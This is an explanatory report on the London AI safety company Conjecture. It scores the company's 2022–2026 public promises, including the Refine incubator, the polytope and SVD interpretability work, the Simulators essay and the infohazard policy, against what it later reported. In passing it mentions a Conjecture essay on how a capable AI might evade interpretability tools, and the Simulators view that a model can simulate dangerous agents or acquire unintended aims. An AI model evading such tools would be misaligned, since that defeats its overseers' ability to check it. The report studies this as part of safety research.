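# Conjecture's public plans from 2022 to 2026: what the AI safety company promised and what it reported

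## Conjecture, its public plans, and how they can be scored

Conjecture was a London company that worked on artificial intelligence (AI) safety between 2022 and 2026. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022 and announced it publicly on 8 April as an alignment research startup. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. The company first studied how AI models work inside, then moved to its own design programme, called cognitive emulation, and then to tools for software developers, while its leaders began campaigning on policy. In March 2026 Leahy, the chief executive, announced that the project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

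Conjecture said a lot publicly about what it planned to do. Some plans were for a specific product or series of articles, and a few included a date. Many of the results are also public, so anyone can check the plans against them.

### The terms behind the plans

Most of Conjecture's research concerned language models, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers use an algorithm that processes large amounts of text and adjusts these numbers until the network predicts the next word well, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows.

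Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those rules by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal computations. A summary in *Latest Articles*, the list of posts on Conjecture's website, describes the aim as explaining what a network has learned "at a nuts-and-bolts level". This matters for alignment because someone who could read a model's workings would not have to judge its safety from its answers alone.

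Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, though definitions vary. In its launch post, Conjecture (2022) wrote that it expected AGI soon and that the first one would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. It also generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that networks keep getting more capable as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. These beliefs explain why the company was in a hurry, which explains much about how it raised money.

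### From EleutherAI to venture capital

Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in 2020 to build open versions of companies' proprietary large language models. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, the group's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest open-source language models when released. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. Others, such as Adam Shimi, had been independent alignment researchers.

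The investors that Conjecture named at launch included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Arthur Breitman, Andrej Karpathy, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders kept control of the company, with a supermajority of the voting shares and Leahy in the only board seat. They intended to keep this arrangement indefinitely, even if the company went public.

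Why take venture capital at all, when charitable donors were paying for a lot of alignment research? Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, put the question the day after the launch, in a public session that adamShimi hosted as *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). Perez pointed out that donor money seemed abundant, that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable products tend to speed up the race between AI developers. Leahy answered all three points:

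- On money, the founders had wanted an eight-figure sum at once. Donors were not generally giving that much to unproven teams, and they attached more conditions than the investors did.
- On resources, separate teams would build the products on top of the company's internal systems, so the work would take little from alignment research.
- On the race, existing AI already left so much room for new products that Conjecture would not need to compete on capabilities.

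Leahy said Conjecture would have changed its strategy if donors had offered $200 million a year for alignment work. The answer on resources was a forecast of how a small company would spend its time, and in April 2022 Conjecture had no product to test it on. In the same session, Leahy said the company would spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then move on to product prototypes.

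Leahy also told adamShimi's audience that within five years Conjecture wanted to be able to repeatedly turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own line of alignment research. When Leahy (2024) wrote *Conjecture*, the company had grown from 7 people to 20. Its closure was announced about a year before the five years were up.

### Six statements in four years

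Conjecture published dozens of research posts, but only a few documents represent the company as a whole. *Conjecture (org)*, an index of posts about the company on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the November 2022 retrospective to the three founders and Chris Scammell, and the cognitive emulation proposal to Leahy and Alfour.

| Date | Statement | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
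| 8 April 2022 | Launch post | – |
| 23 November 2022 | Retrospective on the first eight months | 7½ |
| 25 February 2023 | Proposal for cognitive emulation (CoEm), a way to build AI from understood parts that reason as humans do | 3 |
| 15 February 2024 | Second-anniversary post | just under 12 |
| 2 December 2024 | Roadmap for cognitive software, programs that carry out instructions one could give a person but could not write as ordinary code | 9½ |
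| March 2026 | Closing retrospective | 15 to 16 |

The six documents appeared at irregular intervals, with gaps of three months to well over a year. Only the anniversary post was tied to a calendar date. It is also the least substantial of the six, a short letter about the company's mood and direction. Without it, there is a gap of 21 months between the CoEm proposal and the roadmap. In the launch post, Conjecture promised to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, but it set no timetable for reporting on its own progress.

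Conjecture also published fewer ordinary posts over time. Its own list has 32 entries for the ten and a half months from the launch to the CoEm proposal, and eight for the following twelve months. In June 2026 the newest article on its website was still the December 2024 roadmap, because Leahy had published the closing retrospective on a personal newsletter. Promises from the first year therefore had a good chance of a follow-up within months, but those from December 2024 got none until the company closed.

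### How to score a promise

Some promises are stated outright, such as Conjecture's promise at launch to run an incubator for new researchers. Others are implied because a plan can't work without them. For example, a plan to pay for research out of products implies customers and revenue. Implied promises require more judgement, and a sceptical reader should give them less weight.

Promises can also be dated or undated. "In about a month" is a loose date, while the launch post gave no date for its "upcoming" series of articles on language models. An undated promise can't be late while the company is still operating, but it is due by the time the company closes.

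In much of the launch post, Conjecture describes what it aims, wants or plans to do. Such statements count as promises if they describe a result that an outsider could later look for. "Make the future go well", which Leahy gave in 2024 as the founders' goal, is too vague to count.

Each promise then has one of four outcomes:

- Delivered. The thing appeared in public in roughly the form that Conjecture had described. Whether it was any good is a separate matter.
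- Judged unsuccessful by the company. Conjecture did the work and later wrote that it had fallen short, as when Conjecture reported in November 2022 that one line of research had gone much more slowly than expected. Criticism from outsiders does not earn a promise this label.
- Replaced with an explanation. Conjecture dropped or changed the plan and told readers why.
- Unreported. No later public document accounts for it.

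The last label is the easiest to get wrong, because a single overlooked post can make it false. The company's website lists 40 posts up to February 2024, but the list is incomplete. For instance, it omits a post about an alignment conference in Japan that appears in the index on LessWrong. That index has 59 entries, but some are by outsiders writing about the company.

The plans have to be scored against their original wording, because later accounts differ from it. Conjecture writes on its history page that it has always seen the core problem of advanced AI as "the control problem" and set out to solve it from the start. In its launch post, however, it wrote about alignment throughout and mentioned control only when describing the founders' control of the company. Some writers use the two terms for much the same thing, so this may be a change of vocabulary. But Leahy distinguished them in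 February 2024. He defined control as building systems that do exactly what one tells them, and alignment, a far harder problem, as building systems that want what people want. Scoring the 2022 plans against control, the narrower goal, would therefore be too lenient.

### One incubator, three outcomes

In its launch post on 8 April 2022, Conjecture wrote that it would open applications for its incubator "in about a month", or around 8 May. The promise is small enough to follow from start to finish.

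Shimi did open applications for Refine, a three-month paid fellowship in Conjecture's offices for people who wanted to develop their own alignment ideas. The call for applications offered four or five places starting in July or August and allowed a month for each decision, so it must have gone out by about June. GreaterWrong's *Refine*, a dated list of posts from the programme, shows participants publishing their work by 20 August. The timing is close enough to "about a month" to count as delivered.

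The incubator's purpose was to produce researchers with radically different research agendas of their own. Shimi reviewed the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published on 24 November 2022. Of the five participants, two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were close to established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found an opening in building up the research field, and one felt the need for more training first. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by the original measure. This report therefore classes this second promise as judged unsuccessful by the company.

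The call for applications had also told readers to expect further cohorts. Shimi cancelled them and gave three reasons: doing the job properly would take more effort, another training programme (SERI MATS) was already bringing in researchers successfully, and Shimi's own team at Conjecture had more neglected work to do. This third promise therefore counts as replaced with an explanation.

So one project can receive several scores, and the number of promises depends on how finely one divides them. The scores also leave out side benefits, and a programme that missed its target may still have been useful. Refine's participants published around 25 posts, and in an exit survey all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi's post is unusually easy to score because it restates the target, counts the results and gives a verdict, all within weeks of the end of the programme.

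### What secrecy does to the scores

Conjecture kept some of its work private, and said so from the first day. Its rule was non-disclosure by default, so staff kept research private unless an internal review cleared it for release. The same default applied to the models it trained. The company was worried about infohazards, which here means findings that could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Leahy expected that serious alignment work would almost inevitably turn up such findings, and argued that nobody can take back information once it has spread.

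This policy is reasonable for a company with those beliefs, but it makes its plans harder to score. Public silence about a project doesn't show that the work stopped, since it may have succeeded and stayed private. Outsiders also can't give credit for work they can't see. In February 2024 Leahy wrote that the company had built state-of-the-art language models, but without a public model or measurements, readers can only treat this as the company's own account.

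When Conjecture left a question unanswered, the silence alone did not show why. In the April 2022 question session, a reader asked whether and how interpretability tools would carry over to more general AI systems. Leahy replied that the company expected they would, but that the explanation might be infohazardous and would have to go through internal review first. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded, and nobody replied in the thread, which adamShimi had opened. The reviewers may have said no, the review may never have taken place, or Leahy may have just missed the question. In the same session, Leahy promised a fuller answer to a question about moral philosophy "at a later date". No answer followed in the thread, though secrecy is very unlikely to have been the reason.

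Outsiders can judge Conjecture's plans only by comparing its public statements with its public results, though one could object that this is unfair to a secretive company. Asked how Conjecture would prove to other developers that it was not racing them, Leahy told adamShimi's audience that no reliable mechanism existed, and offered public statements and consistent conduct "where observable". The founders had also made sure that no investor or outside director could hold them to their plans.

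Secrecy also explains silence about some promises much better than others. An unpublished finding about a language model's internals may well have been too risky to share. But a product has to reach customers and an incubator has to advertise its places, so where Conjecture went quiet about plans like these, it more likely dropped them.

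## The April 2022 launch plan and the research it produced

### What Conjecture committed to

In its launch post, Conjecture named three initial directions for research:

- New ways of thinking about language models. Staff would develop the idea that a model like GPT is a simulator of many different texts and characters, as opposed to an agent with goals of its own. A series of posts on this was "upcoming".
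- Scalable mechanistic interpretability. The company wanted findings that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. Its examples included finding and editing the facts stored in a language model, and training one model to label the parts of another.
- History and philosophy of alignment. Staff would map the existing approaches, translate between them and revisit ideas that others had dropped too soon. This direction also had an "upcoming" series, on pluralism in alignment.

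Conjecture also promised regular posts, internal review of everything it shared, a way to host independent researchers who had their own funding, and the incubator that became Refine. It planned to sell products but did not yet know which. It intended to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", that is, without making the most advanced AI more capable.

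Readers pressed Leahy on this last point in the question session, and one noted that the company's website called Conjecture an artificial general intelligence (AGI) company. Leahy replied that the wording was overzealous and that speeding up progress towards AGI was not the goal. Asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Leahy believed used publicly available models, Leahy gave three reasons for training its own. Researchers could train the same model at several sizes and compare the results. Some behaviour might appear only in models close to the state of the art, most of which were private. Such models would also help with products. The third reason is in tension with the promise, because a company that sells products built on near-frontier models has a commercial reason to keep up with the frontier.

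In Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), the founders criticized nearly all of the results.

### The polytope paper

The interpretability team's main output was a long paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. In it, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had been describing neural networks in terms of the wrong basic units.

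A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers and passes on one number, its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability much harder. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Black and colleagues found that one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

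The usual remedy is to look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. This approach assumes that the direction of a layer's activations represents the meaning and that their size represents only its strength. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling the activations for a photograph of a cougar while keeping their direction fixed. The network's classification changed from cougar to cheetah, though it should not have changed if size represented only strength.

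The cause is the step that makes a network more than a long multiplication. In many networks each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w · x + b)

This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A toy network might have one input x and two such neurons, one computing max(0, x − 1) and the other max(0, 3 − x), and add their outputs. When x is below 1, only the second neuron is on, and the total is 3 − x. Between 1 and 3, both are on, and the total is 2. Above 3, only the first is on, and the total is x − 1. The network therefore follows a different straight-line formula in each of three regions. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 keeps its direction but moves it into a region with another formula. Scaling up the activations for a cougar can go wrong in the same way.

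Real networks do the same in many dimensions. Each first-layer neuron cuts the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary, and later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones. The pieces are polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of polygons. Within each polytope, the whole network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. A string of ones and zeros, called a spline code, identifies each polytope by recording which neurons are on. In the toy network the three codes are 01, 11 and 10. The codes of two polytopes that share a boundary differ in one place, so the network usually treats inputs from both in nearly the same way.

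Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes, and they drew three predictions from this.

#### Do small regions have a single meaning?

The first prediction was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions, each with one meaning. The team took activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small and grouped nearby ones with a standard clustering algorithm. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering by spline code, which records only whether each neuron is on or off, also worked.

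This is weaker evidence for polytopes than it seems. Networks treat similar inputs similarly, so small enough regions should have one meaning whether or not polytopes are the right unit. The researchers acknowledged that networks behave this way and noted that nearest-neighbour search depends on it. They also ran a test that could have favoured polytopes over directions, extracting 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small and comparing them with the clusters. If polytopes were all that mattered, these directions might have changed meaning along their length, but most had a single meaning.

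#### Do boundaries separate meanings?

For the second prediction, the team measured how densely boundaries are packed between the activations for two images. They counted the places in which the two spline codes differ and divided by the straight-line distance between the activations:

density = (number of neurons that switch) / (distance)

Dividing by distance matters because activations for different kinds of object lie further apart, so a path between them would cross more boundaries anyway. Pairs of images from different classes had denser boundaries between them than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The researchers warned readers that the vertical axis of their chart started at 80%. The gap widened in layers nearer the output, where activations reflect more of what an object is and less of its lines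 and curves. An untrained network did not show the effect.

That last comparison partly answers a commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, who objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random settings. Training does change where the boundaries go. But the commenter mainly asked whether polytopes make a network easier to understand, and a small difference in density doesn't settle that.

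#### Do boundaries mark where a direction stops working?

The third prediction was that the network would change its answer when a scaled activation crossed a dense band of boundaries. The team found a dense band about halfway between the original activation and zero. When they scaled activations up, the answer often changed in places with few boundaries. Black and colleagues called the prediction partially supported and concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

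"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" says in its discussion section that it is unclear whether the gains from using polytopes were worth the added complexity. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, which blurs the boundaries between polytopes. The researchers also had not worked out how to handle attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words.

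Another drawback of clustering is that it puts each activation into exactly one group, while a picture of a dog contains fur, a face and a tail at once. Sharkey later acknowledged in a forum discussion that the team had wanted to capture the single meaning of small regions, and so had chosen a method that does not break activations into parts. Conjecture next turned to sparse autoencoders, which allow several features at a time.

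In its November retrospective, Conjecture judged that the paper offered a new perspective but had "negligible" practical use. The company wanted interpretability research to let people do something they could not do before, and nobody could say how to use polytopes to read a network better. It also thought the team had spent too long polishing the paper, partly because the company had overestimated how much polished work would help it raise money. The paper also fell short on scale, which the retrospective does not mention. The launch plan was for research that scales to many billions of parameters, but the paper's language-model experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has a little over 100 million.

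The team also published an essay on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, which Conjecture faulted for being conceptual rather than technical.

### *Simulators*

The most widely read result of the launch plan was *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a researcher writing as janus. It grew out of work at Conjecture and developed the first of the three research directions.

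Earlier writers on alignment had sorted future AI into types. *Janus' Simulators*, an explanatory post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises these as agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, meaning any model of its kind trained to predict the next piece of text, is none of these.

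The essay starts with how a language model produces text. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a story, a proof or an argument between two people. The essay distinguishes the model, which it calls the simulator, from the characters and processes in the text, which it calls simulacra.

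Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but aren't judged by the student's score. Janus argued that people are mistaken when they conclude from a wrong answer that GPT doesn't know something, because they have tested only one of the characters it can produce. A different prompt may produce a more capable one, and users kept finding that GPT-3 could do things that earlier tests had missed.

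The same distinction applies to goals. A model can write a scene in which two characters have opposite aims without keeping either aim after the scene ends. Janus stated this as the *prediction orthogonality thesis*: a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goals with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. It can also predict things that have no goals, such as the weather.

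Janus argued that training gives the model itself no incentive to develop a goal, such as making text easier to predict. During training the model predicts text that already exists. It never writes anything whose consequences affect its score, so it gets no reward for steering what comes next. This differs from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and training rewards it for the results.

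The characters can still be dangerous. Janus accepted another writer's point that a model's output can act like a dangerous agent even if the model doesn't care about consequences. The essay's claims also hold only if training has produced a network that predicts and has not picked up some other aim, which janus listed as an open question. A user can learn from the essay's idea that a different prompt may produce a different character, but would still need interpretability to explain which computations inside the network produced either one.

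Janus meant the essay to open a series, and planned a next post on the physics analogy and later ones on how to specify and control simulacra, but warned that there was no telling how many would appear. At least one later post had appeared by November, on mode collapse, the tendency of some tuned models to give much the same output each time. The post attributed this to training on human feedback, but according to a correction noted in the retrospective, OpenAI had not trained the InstructGPT model that way.

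Conjecture wrote that *Simulators* had been popular and that it hoped the essay had sharpened people's intuitions. Experienced alignment researchers, who already had their own intuitions about such models, had not found it helpful. The company regretted spending months on one main output instead of running short projects aimed at specific disagreements, and judged that the whole line of work had moved much more slowly than expected.

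Both halves of that verdict can be true. A new vocabulary is most useful to people who don't yet have one. The launch post had offered this direction partly as "an alternative perspective on alignment", and the essay succeeded in providing that. The standard in the retrospective, progress on the alignment problem itself, was much higher.

### The epistemology posts

Adam Shimi led the work on the history and philosophy of alignment, which the company called epistemology (the study of how people come to know things). The work was about how researchers should study a problem when they don't yet know how to test solutions to it. One of the posts, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, gives reasons to expect alignment to be hard.

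Shimi's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed people working from many starting points, because different ways of framing the problem bring out different evidence, which researchers may be able to combine later. The field had few such people. Newcomers tended to think they needed a background in machine learning, and those who started alone got almost no feedback on their ideas.

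In November Conjecture credited the team with taking on questions that few others were studying, and wrote that the work had clarified much of the company's own strategy. But it concluded that the posts had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". This direction produced the fewest visible results of the three, though Shimi built Refine on its argument for pluralism.

### Refine

Refine's design followed from that argument. Existing programmes mostly placed newcomers under established researchers, who passed on their own approaches. Shimi wanted people who would develop new ones, so participants did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda or Shimi's ideas. They received travel, housing and about $3,000 a month after tax. They would spend the first month studying the assumptions behind existing approaches, and the other two coming up with ideas, testing them and choosing one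 that deserved about six months of funding.

Shimi had said in April that experience in alignment could be a drawback if it tied applicants too firmly to familiar ways of thinking. He wanted applicants with initiative and an interest in sources of evidence that the field had not used.

By the third round of posts, in September, the five participants were mostly producing and revising ideas, and explaining them clearly to outsiders could wait until October. Shimi reported in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that one participant had not written a post because they were trying out a research support role. The Alignment Forum's list of Refine posts includes a proposal for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, as well as one participant's thoughts on a safety course and a newcomer's guide to the field.

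None of the five came out with a radically different agenda. In the postmortem, published by Conjecture, Shimi traced this to three stages of the programme:

- Recruitment. Shimi had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied much of the field. The applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist.
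- Selection. Independent researchers need to want to start at once, cope with the strain of working alone, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Every participant was weak in at least one of these.
- Teaching. The sessions had mostly covered two of Shimi's own topics and feedback on ideas. Shimi now thought that participants should have begun with structured exercises, a tour of current research, and practice at finding holes in existing views of the problem.

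The third point qualifies the theory behind the programme. Shimi had worried that knowing too much about the field would limit people's ideas, but ended up wanting to teach more of it, earlier. With only five people and no comparison group, the programme could not show which of the causes mattered most.

Shimi also came to doubt Refine's goal, because training new people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense with decades to spare, but Conjecture expected AGI soon. Conjecture's own summary was more favorable than "0/5", concluding that Refine had worked better for bringing people into the field than for producing research.

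### The infohazard policy

Conjecture had operated on non-disclosure by default since April, and on 29 July it published the rules as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code or a technique for training networks faster. This included the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique, since revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

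The policy put each project at one of three levels:

| Level | Who could know | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Everything about the project stays on the list unless its members agree in writing to an exception |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another alignment organisation | No publication; staff may tell only members of the named groups, and then let colleagues at Conjecture know that they have |
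| Public | Everyone | Staff still use discretion, because nobody can withdraw it |

The argument for keeping secrets even from colleagues was that a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. These figures assume that people leak independently of one another, but the general point does not depend on this.

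It was easier to make a project secret than to make a private one public. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy, as infohazard coordinator, had to justify a refusal. To make a private project public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. Conjecture had not yet decided who these outsiders would be. It gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well-known alignment researchers, as examples of people it was considering, and asked readers for more names.

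Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders, would be fired immediately. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect, though the company might bring in outside reviewers. The founders were therefore responsible for policing themselves, and they also controlled the board.

Conjecture published the rules partly to make itself accountable, writing "shame on us if we break this principle". Publication could achieve this only in part, because outsiders could see that Conjecture had a policy but could not see a breach that stayed inside the company.

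The other aims were to make it easier for organisations to share sensitive work and to start a discussion that would lead to better policies. In November Conjecture reported that many people and organisations had praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one. The company knew of only one that had privately adopted such a policy.

### The commitments, scored

| Launch commitment | Outcome |
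|---|---|
| A series on language models as simulators | Delivered: *Simulators* and at least one later post by November 2022 |
| Progress from that line of research | Judged unsuccessful by the company |
| Interpretability research that scales to very large models | Judged unsuccessful by the company |
| A series on pluralism in alignment | Delivered, as a handful of posts |
| Progress from history and philosophy | Judged unsuccessful by the company |
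| Regular posts on the Alignment Forum | Delivered in the first year |
| An incubator | Delivered |
| New research directions from the incubator | Judged unsuccessful by the company |
| A home for independent researchers with their own funding | Unreported |
| Internal review of infohazards | Delivered, with published rules |
| Products on the market | Delivered, from early 2023 |
| No pushing of the capabilities frontier | No score possible |

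Conjecture appears to have done most of what it had said it would do, and then decided that the research had not achieved its purpose.

The interpretability score is based on the company's statement that its research had not revealed new methods for making networks more interpretable. It doesn't depend on the launch post's examples, such as editing stored facts, because Conjecture offered those only as things it might try. The score for "regular posts" is generous. The LessWrong index and the company's own list show a busy first year, but the posts later thinned out, and the promise had no end date.

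The home for independent researchers is the only commitment marked unreported. In November Conjecture described handling funds for two training programmes, SERI MATS's London cohort and ARENA, but that is a different service. The lack of a report is weak evidence that the commitment went unmet, since a few researchers could easily have used desks in the office without anyone writing a post about it.

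Products came later than Leahy had implied in the question session, where he expected prototypes after a few months of building infrastructure. In late November, the company had only recently started a product team and was working on early demos. Its first public product, a transcription service called Verbalize, appeared in early 2023. That is enough to count the promise of products as delivered, though the launch plan also depended on them earning money for research.

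Conjecture's promise not to advance the capabilities frontier can't be scored. The company repeated it in November, writing that it would not build beyond the state of the art for the sake of its products. A record-breaking release would have shown that Conjecture had broken the promise, but its models were private by default, so outsiders could not confirm that it had kept it.

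## The November 2022 retrospective and the promises it made

The criticisms of polytopes, *Simulators* and Refine were part of a broader criticism of Conjecture's work. On 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black, Alfour and Chris Scammell wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They included its coordination work, which they said had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety. They then described the changes Conjecture would make. Several were promises that outsiders could check, and one produced what was probably the company's most influential technical work.

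### The standard and the causes

Conjecture judged its progress by an absolute standard because "reality does not grade on a curve". It expected AGI soon, so it thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. It wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works". Work that only supported research did not count. For example, Conjecture considered the software its engineers had built for running and studying large language models comparable to that of many large industry labs, but gave it no credit as progress on alignment.

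Very few research groups could pass this test after eight months, so failing it says little about how Conjecture compared with others. The causes that the authors gave are more useful, because they concern choices the company could change:

- Too much polish. Besides hoping to impress funders, staff had been afraid of embarrassing themselves.
- Months spent on funders. The company first approached the established donors to alignment research, which took much longer than expected and used up senior staff's time. For a few months it also shaped its research to be easy for funders to follow, which slowed the research down.
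- Late product work. In hindsight, the authors thought Conjecture should have built products sooner and relied more on venture capital. They wrote that money for alignment was scarce "even before factoring in recent events", presumably the collapse of FTX earlier that month.

The time spent on donors is surprising, because Leahy had explained in April why the founders preferred investors. Conjecture apparently approached donors anyway, and later said it had discussed its plans in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, and about 15 people who recommended grants for the fund.

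### Was the standard fair?

Three people replied to Leahy and the other authors on the Alignment Forum, and none called the verdict too harsh. Ben Pace, whose Bay Area offices the Conjecture team had visited, wrote that he had seen an 87% chance that the company would turn out less competent at alignment than it had. He also appreciated that the authors distinguished work they liked from work that made progress.

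Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepted the company's own standard and agreed that nothing it had done had reached the hard core of alignment, so by that measure it had not yet succeeded. Pace used a different measure, by which Conjecture had done well, but the two did not disagree about the facts.

Pace and Nanda disagreed more openly about cooperation between AI organisations. Pace thought Conjecture had been so keen to keep everyone friendly that it avoided telling people their work might be dangerous. Nanda replied that complete frankness can end cooperation that everyone would have considered an improvement, and that people can hold clear beliefs without voicing all of them.

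Pace also worried about the product plans. He guessed that a product business would need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that alignment would suffer in the meantime.

Alex Flint questioned Conjecture's remedy of switching from long projects to short research cycles, which Flint described as two-week sprints. Flint thought the people who had made real progress on alignment had done so by concentrating on the problem for a long time. Flint also asked how the company chose what to work on in each sprint, and got no answer on the Alignment Forum.

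### The promises and their outcomes

| Promise in November 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A post setting out one agenda for interpretability, language-model research, epistemology and research tools | Replaced with an explanation: Conjecture argued for cognitive emulation instead |
| New interpretability results "in the next month or so" | Delivered on time |
| Faster and rougher publishing | Delivered for the first few months |
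| A separate product arm called Lemma Labs | Unreported |
| Public debates on research disagreements | Delivered: two discussions |
| Support for the training programmes MATS and ARENA | Delivered |

Conjecture was already drafting the agenda post and asked for feedback on it once it was ready. It still thought a wide range of research bets gave the best chance of success, but said that limited money forced it to choose one unifying agenda. *Conjecture second hiring round*, a hiring notice from the same time, instead described an organisation that would be capable of "significantly scaling up and diversifying research directions". Three months later, Conjecture published its proposal for cognitive emulation, which had a different aim from the agenda it had described.

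Conjecture set no end date for its promise to publish faster. The authors warned readers to expect imperfect and "sometimes even stupid" posts, and the company published several short research posts that winter. But its output dropped sharply after February 2023, so the new policy lasted only a few months.

Conjecture planned Lemma Labs as a separately branded business that would build many demos, test them with outside users and keep the ones people liked. Conjecture did release products, but under its own name, and its profile on the job site Wellfound presented commercial products as one of the company's two approaches to making AGI safe. It may have decided that it did not need a second brand, which would be a minor change, but no later public statement seems to explain what happened to Lemma Labs.

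Conjecture had also written that product work would not take resources away from research. By June 2023, outside critics estimated that about a third of the team was working on products. By that estimate, products were no longer a small side project, but research had not necessarily lost resources, since the company could have hired those people specifically for products.

#### The debates

Conjecture started the debates at the end of 2022. According to Miotti (2023), who introduced the series, the aim was to find out where people in the field disagreed and to publish the discussions whenever possible. The company invited people from the main AI developers, research nonprofits and funders. The default topic was how hard alignment is, because Conjecture disagreed with most people about that.

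In one written discussion on 11 December 2022, Alfour debated Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Alfour was pessimistic because AI developers were racing each other, alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and there was little time.

Leahy debated Rohin Shah of Google's AI lab DeepMind that same month. Jimenez (2023) published the transcript, *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, on 1 May 2023. Leahy expected sudden jumps in capability, after which a system's behaviour would move far from what its developers wanted. Shah was less pessimistic.

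Two discussions are enough to count the promise as kept. In the retrospective, Conjecture also hoped that debates would change what researchers worked on, and there is no public sign that these two did. In *Conjecture: A standing offer for public debates on AI*, the company later described the project as quite technical and aimed at people already deep in the field. It now wanted to debate in front of a much broader audience.

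#### The training programmes

In the retrospective, Conjecture called its handling of funds for MATS and ARENA a "bright spot", and it was still sponsoring both programmes in London in mid-2023.

### Reading directions in a model's weights

Beren Millidge and Sid Black published the first major interpretability result at the end of November. They studied weight matrices, the grids of adjustable numbers with which a language model turns one list of activations into another. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any such matrix M into three simpler ones:

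M = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and so are the columns of V. S contains the singular values, which are zero or positive and which mathematicians list from largest to smallest. The same equation can be written as a sum:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term works like a separate channel. It takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along u. Channels with large singular values have the most effect.

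A direction is only a list of numbers, so Millidge and Black needed a way to turn it into words. They used the method by which GPT-2 chooses its own output. The model keeps a running list of numbers for each position in a text, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. At the end, the model compares the list with a stored list for each of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that match best become the likeliest to come next. Many of the singular directions have the same length as the running list, so the researchers could compare them with tokens in the same way:

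score of a token = v · e

Here e is the token's stored list. Suppose each list has only two numbers and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8). In this invented example, "fire" is stored as (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. "Flame", stored as (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.96. A token stored as (0.8, −0.6) scores 0, and "ice", stored as (−0.6, −0.8), scores −1. The highest-scoring tokens are about fire and the lowest-scoring one is about ice, so a reader could guess what the direction represents.

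Millidge and Black found a direction much like this in GPT-2 Medium. In another part of the model, separate directions produced words related to writing, recordings, journals and social media. Random matrices produced no such themes.

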